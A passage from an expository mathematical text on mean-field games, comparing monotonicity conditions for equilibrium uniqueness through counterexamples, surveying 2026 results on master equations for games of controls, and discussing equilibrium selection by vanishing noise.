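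**Lasry–Lions monotonicity** is the condition from road traffic applied to places instead of roads. It requires places that gain people to become less attractive relative to places that lose them.

**Displacement monotonicity** follows people instead of counting how many are at each place. Take two populations with distributions m and m′, and pair each person in the first, at X, with a person in the second, at X′. If G_x is the slope of the cost with respect to a player's own position, then for every such pairing

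E[(G_x(X, m) − G_x(X′, m′))(X − X′)] ≥ 0.

On average, the player further to the right must have the stronger incentive to move left. This implies that G is convex in a player's own position.

**The slope condition** applies when players need to know only one number σ about the population. It requires that

(F(σ) − F(σ′))(σ − σ′) ≤ (σ − σ′)²

for every horizon and every starting distribution. If the inequality is strict, the response map always has a slope below 1 between any two points, which is the uniqueness test from the first section.

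**The position condition** applies the same test to individual positions. If players respond to assumed final positions X by moving to Y, and to X′ by moving to Y′, then

E[(Y − Y′)(X − X′)] ≤ E[(X − X′)²].

The Lasry–Lions and displacement conditions can be checked on the cost function alone, but checking the slope and position conditions requires first working out how players respond over the whole game.

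In the table, M is the average final position and q is the square root of the average squared final position.

| Final cost G | Lasry–Lions | Displacement | Slope | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x times the average of x³ | no | no | yes | no |
| (x − M/2)²/2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| f(x) times the average of f, with f(x) = 1/(1 + x²) | yes | no | yes | no |
| x²/2 divided by q, or by 1 if q is below 1 | no | yes | no | no |
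| e^(−x) times (2 + the average of sin x) | no | no | yes | yes |

The first row is Graber's game with the cube. It fails both standard conditions, which require the average of x³ to rise whenever the average of x rises. If everyone is at 1, both averages are 1. If three-quarters of the players move to 0 and the rest move to 2, the average of x falls to 0.5 while the average of x³ rises to 2.

In the second row, players want to be near half the average position. This attracts them to each other, which violates the Lasry–Lions condition. But each player's own cost curves upward strongly enough to satisfy the displacement condition. Graber and Mészáros note that this condition first appeared under another name in *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, which used it for the linear–quadratic games of the previous section.

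The fourth row shows that the slope condition is not necessary for uniqueness. Suppose t = 1 and the starting value of q is 9. For an assumed q above 1, players end at q/(q + 1) times their starting position, so the response map is 9q/(q + 1). Its slope is 2.25 just above q = 1, but the map still crosses the diagonal only at q = 8.

Graber and Mészáros conclude that none of the four conditions implies another, but two of their comparisons are weaker than the rest. Their proof that the position condition does not imply the slope condition covers only starting populations with limited spread. Their example separating the Lasry–Lions condition from the slope condition uses a cubic cost with no lowest point, so it compares stationary points instead of best responses. A simpler example is the cost 1/(1 + x²), which does not depend on the population. It satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition trivially,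 but if everyone starts at 0 and has enough time, each player does equally well going left or right. If σ is the average position, many values of σ are then possible responses to any forecast, so the slope condition fails.

### When the cost is unique but the crowd is not

The third row reveals a gap in the usual argument for uniqueness. The cost f(x) = 1/(1 + x²) is like a hill with its top at 0, and it is higher when more people stay near the top. Let everyone start there with t = 4. If the final average of f is A, a player who moves to y pays

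y²/8 + A/(1 + y²).

When A = 1/2, this is lowest at both y = 1 and y = −1, where f equals 1/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to go right, for everyone to go left, or for the players to divide in any proportion. Each player's objective equals 0.375 in all of these equilibria.

The example satisfies even a strong form of the Lasry–Lions condition, in which the inequality is strict whenever the two distributions lead to different costs. This condition therefore determines the cost of each position but not how many people go to each side. Graber and Mészáros say it seems to be a new observation that strong Lasry–Lions monotonicity does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. The strict slope condition does not guarantee one either, because it determines only σ. Both conditions guarantee a unique equilibrium if each player always has a single best path. Private shocks often ensure this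 by smoothing players' expected costs.

The strict position condition avoids the problem because it applies to the positions themselves. Displacement monotonicity also avoids it, even without a strict inequality, because it allows only convex costs, which leave no tie between left and right.

None of the four conditions guarantees a unique equilibrium for every number of players. All four hold in Graber's game with φ(x) = x. But if the game lasts t = N − 1 units of time, the equation φ(tb) = (N − 1)b holds for every b. The game with ten players and t = 9 therefore has infinitely many equilibria, although the limit game has one. For a fixed t, this can happen at only one value of N.

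### Games in which players respond to each other's actions

In the games above, players care where others are. In many markets, they also care what others are doing at that moment. For example, a share price depends on how fast everyone is buying. Mathematicians call games with this feature mean-field games of controls. Each player's best action depends on the others' current actions, so one must solve a fixed-point problem at every instant before working out where the population will go.

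Three papers from 2026 prove that the master equation, which gives a player's value for every possible distribution of the population, has exactly one solution in such games. All three use versions of the Lasry–Lions and displacement conditions, not the slope or position condition.

Jackson and Mészáros (2026), in *Unconditional Well-Posedness of the Master Equation for Monotone Mean Field Games*, impose conditions only on the cost functions. Most earlier results also assumed that the solution of the instantaneous fixed-point problem changes smoothly with the population, which Jackson and Mészáros derive from the costs. Their players face private shocks, and there may also be common noise. They start from the equations for N players, prove bounds on the smoothness of the solutions that do not worsen as N grows, and obtain the master equation's solution as the limit. Standard arguments are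 enough to show that there is a unique mean-field equilibrium, but proving that the master equation has a smooth solution is difficult.

Under the Lasry–Lions or the full displacement condition, the result covers any horizon. A cost that violates the displacement condition by a limited amount is also allowed if the game is short enough. Suppose players want to be near cM, where M is the average final position, and have the final cost (x − cM)²/2 with c above 1. The requirement is then

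t < 1/(c − 1).

In this example the limit is exact. The response map for M has slope tc/(1 + t), which reaches 1 when t = 1/(c − 1). When c = 2, t = 1 and the players' average starting position is 0, every M is an equilibrium.

As in Graber's game, uniqueness can fail when there are few players. Jackson and Mészáros prove that the instantaneous fixed-point problem for N players has a unique solution when N is large enough, and that this solution differs from the one in the limit game by at most order 1/√N.

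*The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also obtains a smooth solution for any horizon. Its version of the displacement condition allows a shortfall of up to λE[(X − X′)²] for a fixed λ, but the players' running costs must satisfy a matching condition. If the curvature of the cost in a player's own position is bounded, the Lasry–Lions condition implies this version for some λ, so the two conditions are closer than they appear in the table. Liu and colleagues impose their conditions after solving the instantaneous fixed-point problem, so checking them requires solving that problem first.

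Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls*, drop the requirement that costs change smoothly with the population. They require only that a small change in the distribution cause at most a proportionally small change in the costs and their slopes. The master equation may then have no smooth solution, but they prove that it has exactly one solution in a weaker sense, even without private shocks. They also show that several definitions of a non-smooth solution proposed by other researchers agree under suitable assumptions. They expect that a standard change of variables would remove the limit on the horizon in Jackson and Mészáros's result.

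### Selection with a trembling hand

When the conditions fail and the limit game has several equilibria, players need some way to choose among them. In 1975 Selten proposed testing equilibria against small mistakes, which lead every player to play each available strategy with at least some small probability. An equilibrium is "trembling hand perfect" if it survives when these probabilities are small enough.

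This definition does not carry over directly to games with a continuum of possible paths, because the paths cannot all have positive probability. Graber instead lets players aim for their best path and disturbs their actual movement with independent random shocks, which they do not plan for. At each moment they use the current expectation of σ, given where everyone has ended up so far. The average includes each player's own position, so they all have the same expectation and cannot form factions. Graber then lets the shocks shrink to zero.

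The example in which σ jumps from 1 to 0 shows what this selects. In the limit game, both values are equilibria if the average starting position m₀ is between 0 and t. The solution with vanishing noise is again the entropy solution, which here selects

- σ = 1 if m₀ is below t/2,
- σ = 0 if m₀ is above t/2.

At m₀ = t/2, a tiny shock determines which value occurs, as it does from an even start in the game with the bent target. Minimising the potential, as in the previous section, selects the same equilibrium on each side of t/2.

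Graber proves that when σ is a smooth function of the final distribution, the error from small shocks shrinks to zero with their size. He measures this error across all starting positions together, so the selection may be undefined at exceptional ones. The ten players in the example with factions start at one of these, since their average is exactly 1/2 and t = 1. Extending the method from finite lists of starting positions to arbitrary distributions also remains an open problem.

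The number selected in this way may not be an equilibrium. Suppose that σ instead jumps up from 0 to 1 when the average final position reaches 0. With t = 1 and m₀ = 0.4, the limit game has no equilibrium, because if players expect 0 they stay where they are and σ is 1, and if they expect 1 they move below 0 and σ is 0. With vanishing noise, players expect 0.4 and move the average to exactly 0. The final value of σ is then 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is right on average but never equals the value that occurs. Graber accepts that the selected equilibrium is sometimes "a fictitious one", but conjectures that it is almost always genuine for a broad class of games with smooth data.

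He also stresses that there is more than one possible rule for selecting an equilibrium. His own rule assumes that players always use the current expectation of σ, and other kinds of random disturbance can select other equilibria. He therefore treats each rule as a modelling choice whose advantages and disadvantages depend on the setting. In the game with the bent target, for instance, vanishing common noise selects a different equilibrium from the one with the lowest cost for players.
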